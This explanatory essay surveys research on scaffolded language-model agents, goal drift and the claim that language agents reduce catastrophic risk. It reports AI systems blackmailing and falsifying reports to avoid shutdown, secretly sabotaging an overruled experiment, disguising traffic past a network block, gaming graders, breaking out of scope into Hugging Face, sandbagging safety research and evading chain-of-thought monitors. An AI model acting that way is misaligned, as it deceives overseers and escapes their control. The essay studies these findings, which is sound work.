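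The foundation obtained the first score with its standard scaffold, which it uses for every company's model, so this is the score to compare with those of other models. It obtained the second with a scaffold that includes features OpenAI designed for managing the context. The main known difference is therefore in *C*, the procedure that selects what the model receives from the history. A system learning how an unfamiliar environment behaves needs the results of its earlier moves, so better selection from the history could plausibly make this much difference. The two scores cannot show which feature helped, or whether the same features would help a weaker model.

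The Next Web covered the result under the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Changing the scaffold did add the last 37 points, but Astra scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 5 with the standard scaffold alone. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra is an AGI.

OpenAI made both the model and the features, and may have trained the model to use them. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. Liu and Han's own results for Claude Opus 5.5 show no such loss. Of the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. A strong model may depend heavily on its scaffold in an unfamiliar environment but hardly at all in ordinary programming, where simple commands give it most of the information it needs.

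### What a weak model gains

A bare model scores zero on any task that involves changing a file, so the entire score comes from adding the first working loop. Later improvements to the scaffold usually add much less. For example, Claude Code and a 100-line program scored nearly the same. They can add more for very small models, which often quit long before using all the steps they are allowed.

Wang and Huang (2026) built Mingbird, a scaffold for models that run on a laptop. On their benchmark, a two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. In those other scaffolds, 53 of the model's 54 runs ended within two minutes, although it had at least ninety minutes, and 31 scored zero. When the model signals that it has finished, Mingbird checks the working folder and makes the model continue if a required file is missing.

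Wang and Huang then switched off five of the six checks of this kind. The average score on 18 new tasks fell by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Giving the model the same instruction in the prompt did not make up for the loss, so the gain came from software that the model could not ignore, which supplied the persistence it lacked. They tested their own scaffold on their own benchmark, which may have favoured it. Still, the failures of the other scaffolds are plausible, and the remedy is simple.

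Retrying a step helps only if the model can sometimes do it, however good the checking is. If a step succeeds half the time on each attempt and the loop catches 80% of failures, the retry formula applied to AutoGPT gives an eventual success rate of 83%.

Wang and colleagues' medical tests contain examples of both. When Gemma4-26B, a mid-sized model, had to find facts in long patient histories, its score ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 depending on the scaffold. A scaffold that handles the context well evidently gave it access to more of the right passages. On tasks that required a whole workflow across many documents, such as finding every clinical trial a patient could join, it scored 0.00 or 0.01 in each of four scaffolds.

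The largest difference in Liu and Han's data is also between models. On the 45 hardest tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15 in every run, whichever scaffold it used, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38. No scaffold came close to making up that difference.

### Why a task score does not measure goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system steers toward an outcome and adjusts to obstacles. A task score depends on both goal-directedness and skill. An agent that scores 50% may have tried every task but lacked the skill for half, or had the skill for all of them but given up on half.

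Vats and Golev's data show that changing the scaffold can change how a model fails even when its score barely changes. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% of tasks in Goose and 50% in OpenHands-SDK, another scaffold. Vats and Golev classified the failures by how each run ended. On 20 of the 50 tasks in Goose, the agent stopped because it was stuck. This happened on only three tasks in OpenHands-SDK, where the agent more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns.

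Agents can also be very persistent and still score low. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful run by the same model in the same scaffold. Those agents kept working on tasks they couldn't solve, whereas Wang and Huang's small model failed mostly by stopping early.

Starace measured something closer to goal-directedness, the share of runs that hit a tool error and still ended with the right answer. On the harder questions, it was 38% in ReAct, 57% in the three-role scaffold and 51% in the one that planned first. The three-role scaffold may have done best because its reviewer caught errors, but Starace did not test this. The measure still reflects knowledge as well as the ability to adjust, since an agent that works around a broken tool may still get the answer wrong.

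A perfect score, on the other hand, requires no goal-directedness if the marking is weak. Dan and colleagues found that the original version of their benchmark marked the work on the same virtual machine that the agent had used. They showed the flaw with a script that leaves the program's code unchanged and replaces Python, which runs the tests, with a file that prints "PASSED". The script received full marks, even though it follows a fixed list of steps and cannot adjust to anything.

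Dan and colleagues' new version grades each solution on a clean machine and blocks the internet while the agent works. Some agents that could not download a missing component built a fake one outside the code they were supposed to submit. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a request to a download server as traffic to the one address the rules allowed, but the block stopped it. This behaviour is directly relevant to whether a system plans around attempts to restrict it, but the benchmark scores only whether the final code passed its tests.

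## Experiments on whether a wrapped model keeps to its goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goal-directedness both in an agent's moves and inside the network that chose them. The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, and had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls, one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to remember anything. The researchers could work out the best move from every square.

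The agent navigated fairly well, with 97% of its moves optimal on grids seven squares wide and 79% on grids fifteen wide. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But it also went after useless keys. It picked up the key in 17% of runs with the door removed, and when two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always override that association.

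The researchers trained probes, small separate networks that try to read information from a model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the grid, getting about 70% of the squares right. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at identifying walls. On this decoded map, 82.5% of the agent's moves were the best available. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were the best moves on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than from failing to keep to the goal.

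The agent's behaviour and its internal map therefore broadly agree, but the 58% figure probably overstates how well. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so many bad moves will fit even a wrong map by chance. The figure was 88% on nearly open grids and only 37% in full mazes, where only one direction is right. There is also no proof that the map drives the moves. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity as if the agent or the goal had moved, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

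### Separating goal-directedness from skill

An agent that loses its way in a maze may simply be bad at mazes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

GD = (*A* − *B*) / (*F* − *B*)

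where *A* is the agent's average result, *B* is the result of acting at random, and *F* is the result it would get by using its abilities in full. They estimated *F* by testing each part of a task separately. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choice gives 15 cm, the model's own skill at measuring blocks would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16 cm. Its score is 0.5, even if a model with better skills could have built 18 cm.

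Most of the eight models scored below 1 on these simple tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. Each measurement of a block was noisy, and the prompt explained that repeated measurements would help. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt helped somewhat, and a discouraging message had the opposite effect.

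The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that this kind of goal-directedness is a property of the trained network and carries over into whatever loop a programmer builds around it. A model that stops early doesn't necessarily lack persistence, though. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage measuring a block ten times. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions.

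### Drifting from the goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. The instruction is still in the context, unlike Yue's instruction in her OpenClaw inbox, whose loss she blamed on compaction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for goal drift by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. Emails and news articles then pressured the agent toward a competing goal, such as profit, but never instructed it to change course. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that went to stocks fitting the original goal, compared with a run without pressure. An agent that put 80% into such stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

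When the prompt stated the goal plainly, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents assigned to cut emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned to maximise profit. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The emails worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance toward pensioners, which suggests that training to be helpful can compete with the goal in the prompt.

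In a harder test, the agent had to first pursue profit as a step toward cutting emissions, then recognise when to switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some more than 90,000 tokens long. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters. Agents failed more often by keeping old stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of intrinsification, in which a system comes to treat a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal.

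They also tested whether the drift came from distance from the original instruction or from the model continuing the pattern of its earlier behaviour. When they replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random sentences, drift grew with the number of such replies. The second explanation is therefore more likely, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

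In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models and found almost no drift. Then they had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across all the tests. Some of the other models evidently identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but did not sell the holdings they had inherited.

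Another of their tests bears on how easily a person can change an agent's goal. After 15 quarters of maximising profit, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. With reasoning on, Sonnet mostly switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. In the picnic errand, deleting one sentence removed the goal, but a long record of behaviour can evidently keep an agent pursuing an old goal after the prompt no longer states it. This complicates the claim that language agents are safer because people can edit their goals.

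These results depend heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while administrators' messages and patients' deaths pushed them toward treating the sickest first. Nearly all the models returned to the assigned ranking after taking over a run that had drifted from it. But keeping to a goal isn't always good, and most of the newer models stuck to this ranking even though many people would want an agent to question it. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

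### Threats, conflicts and blackmail

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment tested what an agent will do to protect itself or its goal. The researchers put models from several companies in fictional workplaces and gave them tools and a goal set by the system prompt. They separately varied whether the goal conflicted with the organisation's and whether the model was under threat of shutdown or replacement. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), models misbehaved under the conflict alone, the threat alone, or both. In the best-known scenario, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

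In the condition with only a conflict, harmful behaviour can still serve the written goal, so the problem is what the model is willing to do to achieve it. The condition with only a threat is closer to Carlsmith's argument, because nobody had written "stay in operation" into the prompt. The model could have adopted that as an instrumental goal, but it could also have been imitating how threatened AIs usually behave in fiction.

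Critics can fairly call the scenarios contrived. TechTalks notes that the researchers deliberately left no easy ethical way out, whereas a real employee or agent can usually ask somebody or accept failure. Anthropic has since conceded part of the objection about fiction. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in the stories it had learned from. They found that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

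But this explanation is less reassuring for an agent than for a chat program, because the scaffold runs a tool request whether or not the model wrote it as part of a story. Events outside the laboratory also look similar. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the original experiments, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) count the hit piece by an OpenClaw agent as a real-world warning sign and interpret it as an attempt to coerce the programmer into accepting the agent's code. The staged scenarios can't show how often such things happen.

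Kutasov and colleagues also explain why good behaviour in conversation didn't carry over to agent loops. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it didn't cover the situations a model faces in an agent loop. The team then tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

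| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Transcripts of an AI passing up a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

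The advice data contained no tools and no AI in danger, but it did as well as a dataset 28 times its size. It worked only when Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude; without that step the rate was 19%. The researchers think this suggests that teaching a model reasons generalises better than teaching it actions.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward have not blackmailed anyone in these tests. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, because Anthropic trained it on scenarios that resembled the tests. The same kind of training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

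Other companies' models have done badly in a different test. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models from Google and Chinese developers each prepare a company's annual reports five times, warning that repeated losses would lead to the model's dismissal. All 40 reports on the two profitable years were accurate, but in the third year of losses, 14 of 20 reported a profit that didn't exist. In some runs, the model also overwrote the original data, and three of the four models denied it when confronted with the evidence. The contrast between good and bad years doesn't by itself show that the threat caused the false reports, because a model might also misreport losses to please the board.

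They then gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas, each with a safe choice that might lead to shutdown and a harmful one that would prevent it. Each model had to give a public thought and a hidden one. In the hidden thoughts, GPT-5-Chat picked the harmful option 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the public ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never picked it and refused most of the questions. Asking a model for both thoughts practically invites it to make them differ, so the faked reports are better evidence.

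Lynch and colleagues ran twelve recent models 20 times each in a fictional AI laboratory, where the project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did. Open interference, in which the agent acted without permission but told the team, was much more common, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it in 13 runs.

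The researchers advise caution about these rates. They had searched for scenarios that would make particular models misbehave, so a low rate may mean only that they didn't find the right scenario for that model. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those and in four of the other eight, but this is too little data to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

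The set-up also supplied the agent's objection. The prompt and workspace files gave Gemini an invented two-month history on the project, including its own earlier protests, and it read them before it acted. It therefore inherited a grievance, much as Menon's models inherited a portfolio. A deployed agent with long-term memory would also start with a history, but that history would be real.

### Are these agents stable enough to have goals?

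Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents are not normal agents. For something to count as an agent, they write, an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, recognise it as the same thing over time and across sessions, and describe it without contradiction. Language models undermine these conditions because they keep no state between calls, produce varying outputs, react strongly to small changes in wording, and receive information about the world only as text. Scaffolds add memory and tools, but in their view this doesn't solve the underlying problem.

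A short reminder in the prompt changed how well Arike's agents kept to their goal, another agent's transcript changed what Menon's agents pursued, and a different name made Claude more likely to misbehave. If any of these can change an agent's goal, it is hard to say what the goal was.

Other results fit Perrier and Bennett's view less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, GPT-5.1 kept to its goal under every kind of pressure in the trading tests, and Everitt's models ranked in a similar order from task to task. Perrier and Bennett also hold that observers can't reliably identify agentic behaviour in a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues have since predicted an agent's next move from that activity with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time, but guessing would get all five right about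 once in a thousand tries.

Instability therefore seems to vary between models and to have shrunk in some newer ones, rather than being a permanent feature of every language agent. The models' lack of state matters less than Perrier and Bennett suggest, because a scaffold can supply continuity by re-sending the same text. Their proposal to measure these properties before and during deployment is still sound.

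### A goal nobody wrote

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating independently what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

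According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. No instruction had given them that aim. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept false solutions. The motive is inferred from the agents' transcripts, which are not fully reliable because, as noze notes, 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed.

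A model may not pursue its written goal because that goal is only part of its input. The probability of each action depends on the weights and everything in the context. The context may contain thousands of lines of past behaviour that fit a different goal, as in the trading experiments. The weights may encode habits that the prompt doesn't mention, such as going after keys, pleasing pensioners or satisfying a check.

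Training could produce that last habit unintentionally. Suppose a model can honestly solve 40% of its training tasks, and 5% of the tasks have a flawed check that accepts a false solution. A model that always tries to solve the task earns an average reward of 0.40. A model that exploits the flawed checks and otherwise does the same work earns 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43. The difference is small, but training would favour the second model over millions of runs. To exploit a check, a model must first find out how it works. Finding this out helps with almost every scored task, so training would tend to reinforce it whatever the prompt asked for. If the habit is strong enough, a new task with a scorer could trigger it even where the prompt forbids it.

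It is unknown whether this happened at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine, after incidents like this one, whether the behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

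## The argument that language agents lower the risk

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, accept that scaffolds turn language models into agents, but argue that this lowers the risk of catastrophe. Writing soon after AutoGPT appeared, they respond to Carlsmith's argument using its own framing. They consider only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AGI, and set aside those that somebody causes deliberately. They think the danger depends mostly on how hard it is to give an AI the goal that people intended, and that this is much easier when the goal is an English sentence in a file.

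### Beliefs, desires and plans as text

In the proposed design, a language model does most of the reasoning, while the software keeps files of plain sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory covering a job, relationships and goals. The software adds whatever the inhabitant observes to a file called the memory stream. It then calls the model to score these memories for importance, pick out the relevant ones and draw general conclusions from them. Once a day it calls the model for a plan, which it also saves and can revise if something unexpected happens. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

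The sentences work as beliefs and desires because of how the software uses them. If someone deleted Sam's ambition from every file, his plan for the next day would probably not include campaigning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument doesn't require the agent to have real beliefs or desires, as long as it behaves as though it did.

A commenter on an early version of the paper pointed out that an agent's saved text may not mean what it appears to mean. Somebody could alter BabyAGI so that it saved the opposite of each task and reversed it when reading it back. The file would then say "Do not write a poem" when the agent was about to write one. The reply was that anyone who knows the software can translate the file. That is right when the reversal happens in code, which people can read, but if training produced a similar distortion in a model's weights, nobody would know how to translate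 the text.

### Three problems with trained goals

Before language agents, developers usually trained AI agents by reinforcement learning, with a formula for the reward. Reward misspecification occurs when the formula rewards something other than what the programmer wants. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent would receive the sentence "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say a model like GPT-4 has enough common sense to know that flipping a brick isn't stacking it.

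Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a rule that works in training but fails elsewhere, even though the reward is right. Another group trained a system to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. In new levels with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predict that a language agent would collect only as many keys as it needed, because its language model understands what keys are for.

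Experimenters have since come close to testing this prediction, with mixed results. The agent that navigated grids usually ignored a key that opened nothing, but it sometimes picked one up, perhaps out of a habit from training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite an early OpenAI model that learned to give helpful answers to harmless questions and then explained how to steal without getting caught. A model can evidently keep a misgeneralised goal when it is placed in a scaffold.

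The remaining problem they discuss is uninterpretability: it is hard to find out why a neural network does what it does. AlphaGo's 37th move in a match against one of the best human players looked like a mistake to commentators but turned out to be pivotal, and AlphaGo gave no reason for it. With a language agent, a person can open the files and read the goal and the plan, or ask the model for the plan's advantages and drawbacks. The network is still opaque, but so is the human brain, and people can predict one another's behavior from what they know of each other's reasons.

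### From 10% to about 1%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the last four steps of Carlsmith's argument, which assume that people have already built AGI. They judge that language agents reduce two of his probabilities "very substantially" and one "moderately". They try a larger reading of those words, in which "very substantially" means a tenfold cut and "moderately" means a cut by half, and a smaller one, in which the cuts are 50% and 25%.

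| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Small reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | About 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Each total is the product of the numbers above it. For Carlsmith, 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099. The large reduction divides the risk by 200 and the small one by about 5. Their main claim, a reduction of roughly a factor of ten, lies between the two, much closer to the small one. They say it is difficult to assign precise probabilities, so the table shows how the reductions combine but is not evidence for their size.

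The reduction in the third row is the hardest to defend. The justification is that people could read an agent's plans and disable it before it gained much power. But the figure applies only if some agents already seek power despite their readable goals. In that case, reading the text may well have failed once already, so it is a weaker reason to expect that people will catch the problem later. If this probability stays at Carlsmith's 0.4, the totals become 0.5% and 3.7%, and the small reduction is less than threefold.

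The estimates also include a judgement about how many developers will choose this design. If language agents carried no risk and every other design kept Carlsmith's 10%, a tenfold reduction would require a 90% chance that the systems that matter are language agents, and the 200-fold reduction would require 99.5%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to be common because they plan well, take instructions in ordinary language, and can explain themselves to customers and governments. They also expect the safety benefits to attract investment. But they allow that such agents may do badly at skills people learn by practice, which would give companies a reason to go back to reinforcement learning.

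### Whether obedient agents are easier to misuse

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents are easier to align but argues that this is a problem, because a method that makes it easier to give an AI the goals people intend also makes it easier to give it harmful ones. More people will then build harmful systems. ChaosGPT's user only had to type five goals. Being able to read an agent's plans can also help people with harmful aims. For example, an organisation that wants an AI to help it make a biological weapon might hold back for fear of an accident, but reading the agent's plans would make it more confident.

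Yum also argues that the harm would probably outweigh the good. A released pathogen can't be recalled, and causing damage is generally easier than keeping a benefit going. Makers of a cancer-detection program also have to satisfy regulators before they can sell it, while criminals face no such delay. Restricting access would not work for long, because software leaks and people lie about their intentions. Training models to refuse has often failed. One journalist could not get ChatGPT to write a phishing email, but easily got a convincing tech-support note urging her editor to install an update. Yum recommends separate measures against misuse and against loss of control, but does not say that people should avoid language agents altogether.

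Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that there is a trade-off but objects to how Yum weighs it. Kirk-Giannini argues that the comparison should be with a world where AI progresses at its normal rate and nobody uses the strategy. That world would also get better surveillance and cancer detection, so neither counts for or against language agents. Yum's table of good and bad outcomes also omits a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to make less likely. Yum does say that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when a virtual assistant gave an unhelpful answer about where to find cheese, but Kirk-Giannini replies that the worry is about advanced systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.

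Kirk-Giannini is right about the method, but its answer depends on the risk one starts with. With the small reduction, the chance of losing control falls from 10% to 1.9%. If the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, extra misuse would have to add more than 8 percentage points of risk to cancel the gain. If the original risk is 1%, the same proportional cut lowers it by only 0.8 points, and a small rise in misuse could cancel that. Neither philosopher estimates how much misuse language agents would add.

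The espionage campaign run through Claude Code suggests another problem that neither of them discusses. An agent's readable goals reveal a user's malicious intent only if the user writes it down, and the operators of that campaign did not.

### The model inside the agent

Yum and Kirk-Giannini agree that language agents are easier to align, and this shared premise has faced the strongest challenges since 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model, which they call GPT-10, that has developed its own goals. Asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this is unlikely because the model has no information that its outputs drive an agent, and so no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so a long scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

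The claim about what the model knows was doubtful even then. AutoGPT, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list as a language agent, sent the model a list of commands and told it to decide without the user's help. When they posted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter added that training does change the weights. The commenter said that companies rate a model's behaviour on fairly long tasks, which in effect teaches it that it is the foundation of an agent, and that bad habits could enter the weights this way. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained to act as an agent and then left to operate is "something quite different from a language agent", and that the existence of less safe designs was no objection to theirs. The commenter replied that the less safe designs would probably be more useful or profitable.

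The commenter's forecast has held up better than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's. They expected reinforcement learning to be a rival to language agents, or at most a module for narrow skills, but companies applied it to the language model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, describes the model as a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

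This brings reward misspecification back during training. The user still writes the goal as a sentence, but the developer has already rewarded the model for passing thousands of automatic checks, and a check that accepts a false solution is the same kind of mistake as the formula for Lego height. The user's sentence determines the agent's task, while habits from training affect how the agent does it. During the Bun port, some instances of Claude replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the written goal much as flipping the brick satisfied the formula.

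A model with an unwanted aim also might not need to store a plan. Another commenter observed that if the same kind of input always leads a model to the same plan, the model can work out the plan again on every call and leave nothing in the files. The aim attributed to the agents that broke into Hugging Face could be an example, since nobody had written it down.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did suggest avoiding the problem by continuing to use a model about as capable as GPT-4 and improving its memory, tools and speed. Developers who followed this advice would probably have fallen behind. AutoGPT ran on GPT-4 and got stuck on birthday parties, and in the experiments that swapped scaffolds, none made up for a much weaker model. So the safest version of the design is also a weak competitor, and it seems unable to reach the 90% in the earlier calculation.

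Other commenters asked about attacks on the underlying model, which use inputs designed to make it misbehave. The reply was that security matters equally for every kind of AI. That understates a weakness of this design. Because its goals are easy to edit, other people can easily edit them too, and strangers exploited this in the OpenClaw study.

One reader worried that language agents would fall behind when the world needed ideas missing from their training data. The reply was that new concepts appear slowly enough for retraining to keep up, and that web access might supply new facts, as it now does. Another question was what would happen if the strategy succeeded. The answer was that humans and language agents might end up in conflict with less readable AI systems. Even on an optimistic view, then, safe agents would not remove the danger from other systems.

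### Whether people can still read the reasoning

Much of the text that people now read to understand an agent is its chain of thought, which the model writes while working through a problem and before it acts. Monitoring programs scan this text for signs of trouble. Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the inquiry would have been much harder without these transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). But a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers had already called this kind of monitoring "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

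GPT-6 Astra bore out the warning. OpenAI's report on the model describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could alter their reasoning text on instruction. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this much control could leave out whatever a monitor looks for. When the prompt mentioned monitoring, Astra sometimes wrote much less, and some of its successful simulated attacks included no reasoning text.

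OpenAI adds in its safety overview that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade. Across all its alignment tests, the company found that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misalignment. The drop is good news if the warnings don't depend on the reasoning text. If they do, a model could also set off fewer of them by writing less incriminating text.

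Another finding involves no instruction to hide. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI experiment with matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. When OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem in their own work, most of the sessions showed no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag it as misalignment. One of the researchers said there was no evidence of strategy, and thought the model might find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly. Even if the model had no strategy, something other than the written task reduced its effort, and a person reading its goals and reasoning would usually have missed it.

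Some of the decline may come from the model's design. Fortune (2026) covered a report that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, called for an industry standard.

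### The conditions under which the argument holds

Language models have largely solved the problem of understanding instructions, and the example of the Lego bricks now seems dated. But they don't always act on what they understand. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks with a limited scope, and in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack on third parties outside that scope. Financial Express reports that the model often acknowledged the limit in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. The behaviour became much rarer when the researchers wrote that anything not on the list was out of scope. Clearer instructions do help, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would expect, but they evidently cannot be the only safeguard.

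Reading an agent's plans is still worthwhile when the task is too complicated for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Seizing power would presumably need a lot of reasoning. Reading plans will remain a protection only if models stay unable to do long planning internally and developers avoid rewarding reasoning text that merely looks innocent.

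Someone also has to read what language agents write. The Bun port produced 690 million tokens, roughly 500 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 17 years to read them, so most of the reading falls to other AI systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated this and suggested that an older model such as GPT-4 could grade every plan for danger and block the bad ones. They also suggested running ten copies of a model and acting only if all ten agree. If each copy independently proposed a harmful plan 10% of the time, all ten would do so once in ten billion cases. But copies share the same weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead most of the others, which makes a different model a better check.

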